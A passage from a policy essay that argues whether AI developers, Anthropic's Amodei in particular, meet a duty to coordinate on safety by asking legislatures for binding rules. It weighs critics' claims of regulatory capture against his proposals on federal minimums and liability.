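A developer can therefore fulfil the duty to start coordination by asking for a law. A legislature can bind companies that refuse to join, and unlike the developers, it answers to voters. A developer that asks for binding rules helps to create a body that can decide, even if that body isn't made up of developers. The September essay called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that Amodei believes we should trust the industry to regulate itself.

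Sacks and Karpf can reply that companies ask for laws that suit them. Amodei's November proposal offers some evidence against this. He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed. He also says that complying with it should not protect a company from liability for harm, which Mowshowitz notes with approval. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for the opposite on both points. Even so, rules that require expensive audits can favour large companies over new ones.

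Amodei's requests would be more convincing if Anthropic also supported rules that it didn't write, including some that burden it more than its rivals. Requesting legislation doesn't excuse a developer from taking the other steps in the meantime, because Congress may take years to act or may never act. Developers could begin the safety talks that Hanley and Rao support before then, and use them to work out a common measure of risk and arrange verification. They could then hand both to whichever public body eventually sets the limit.
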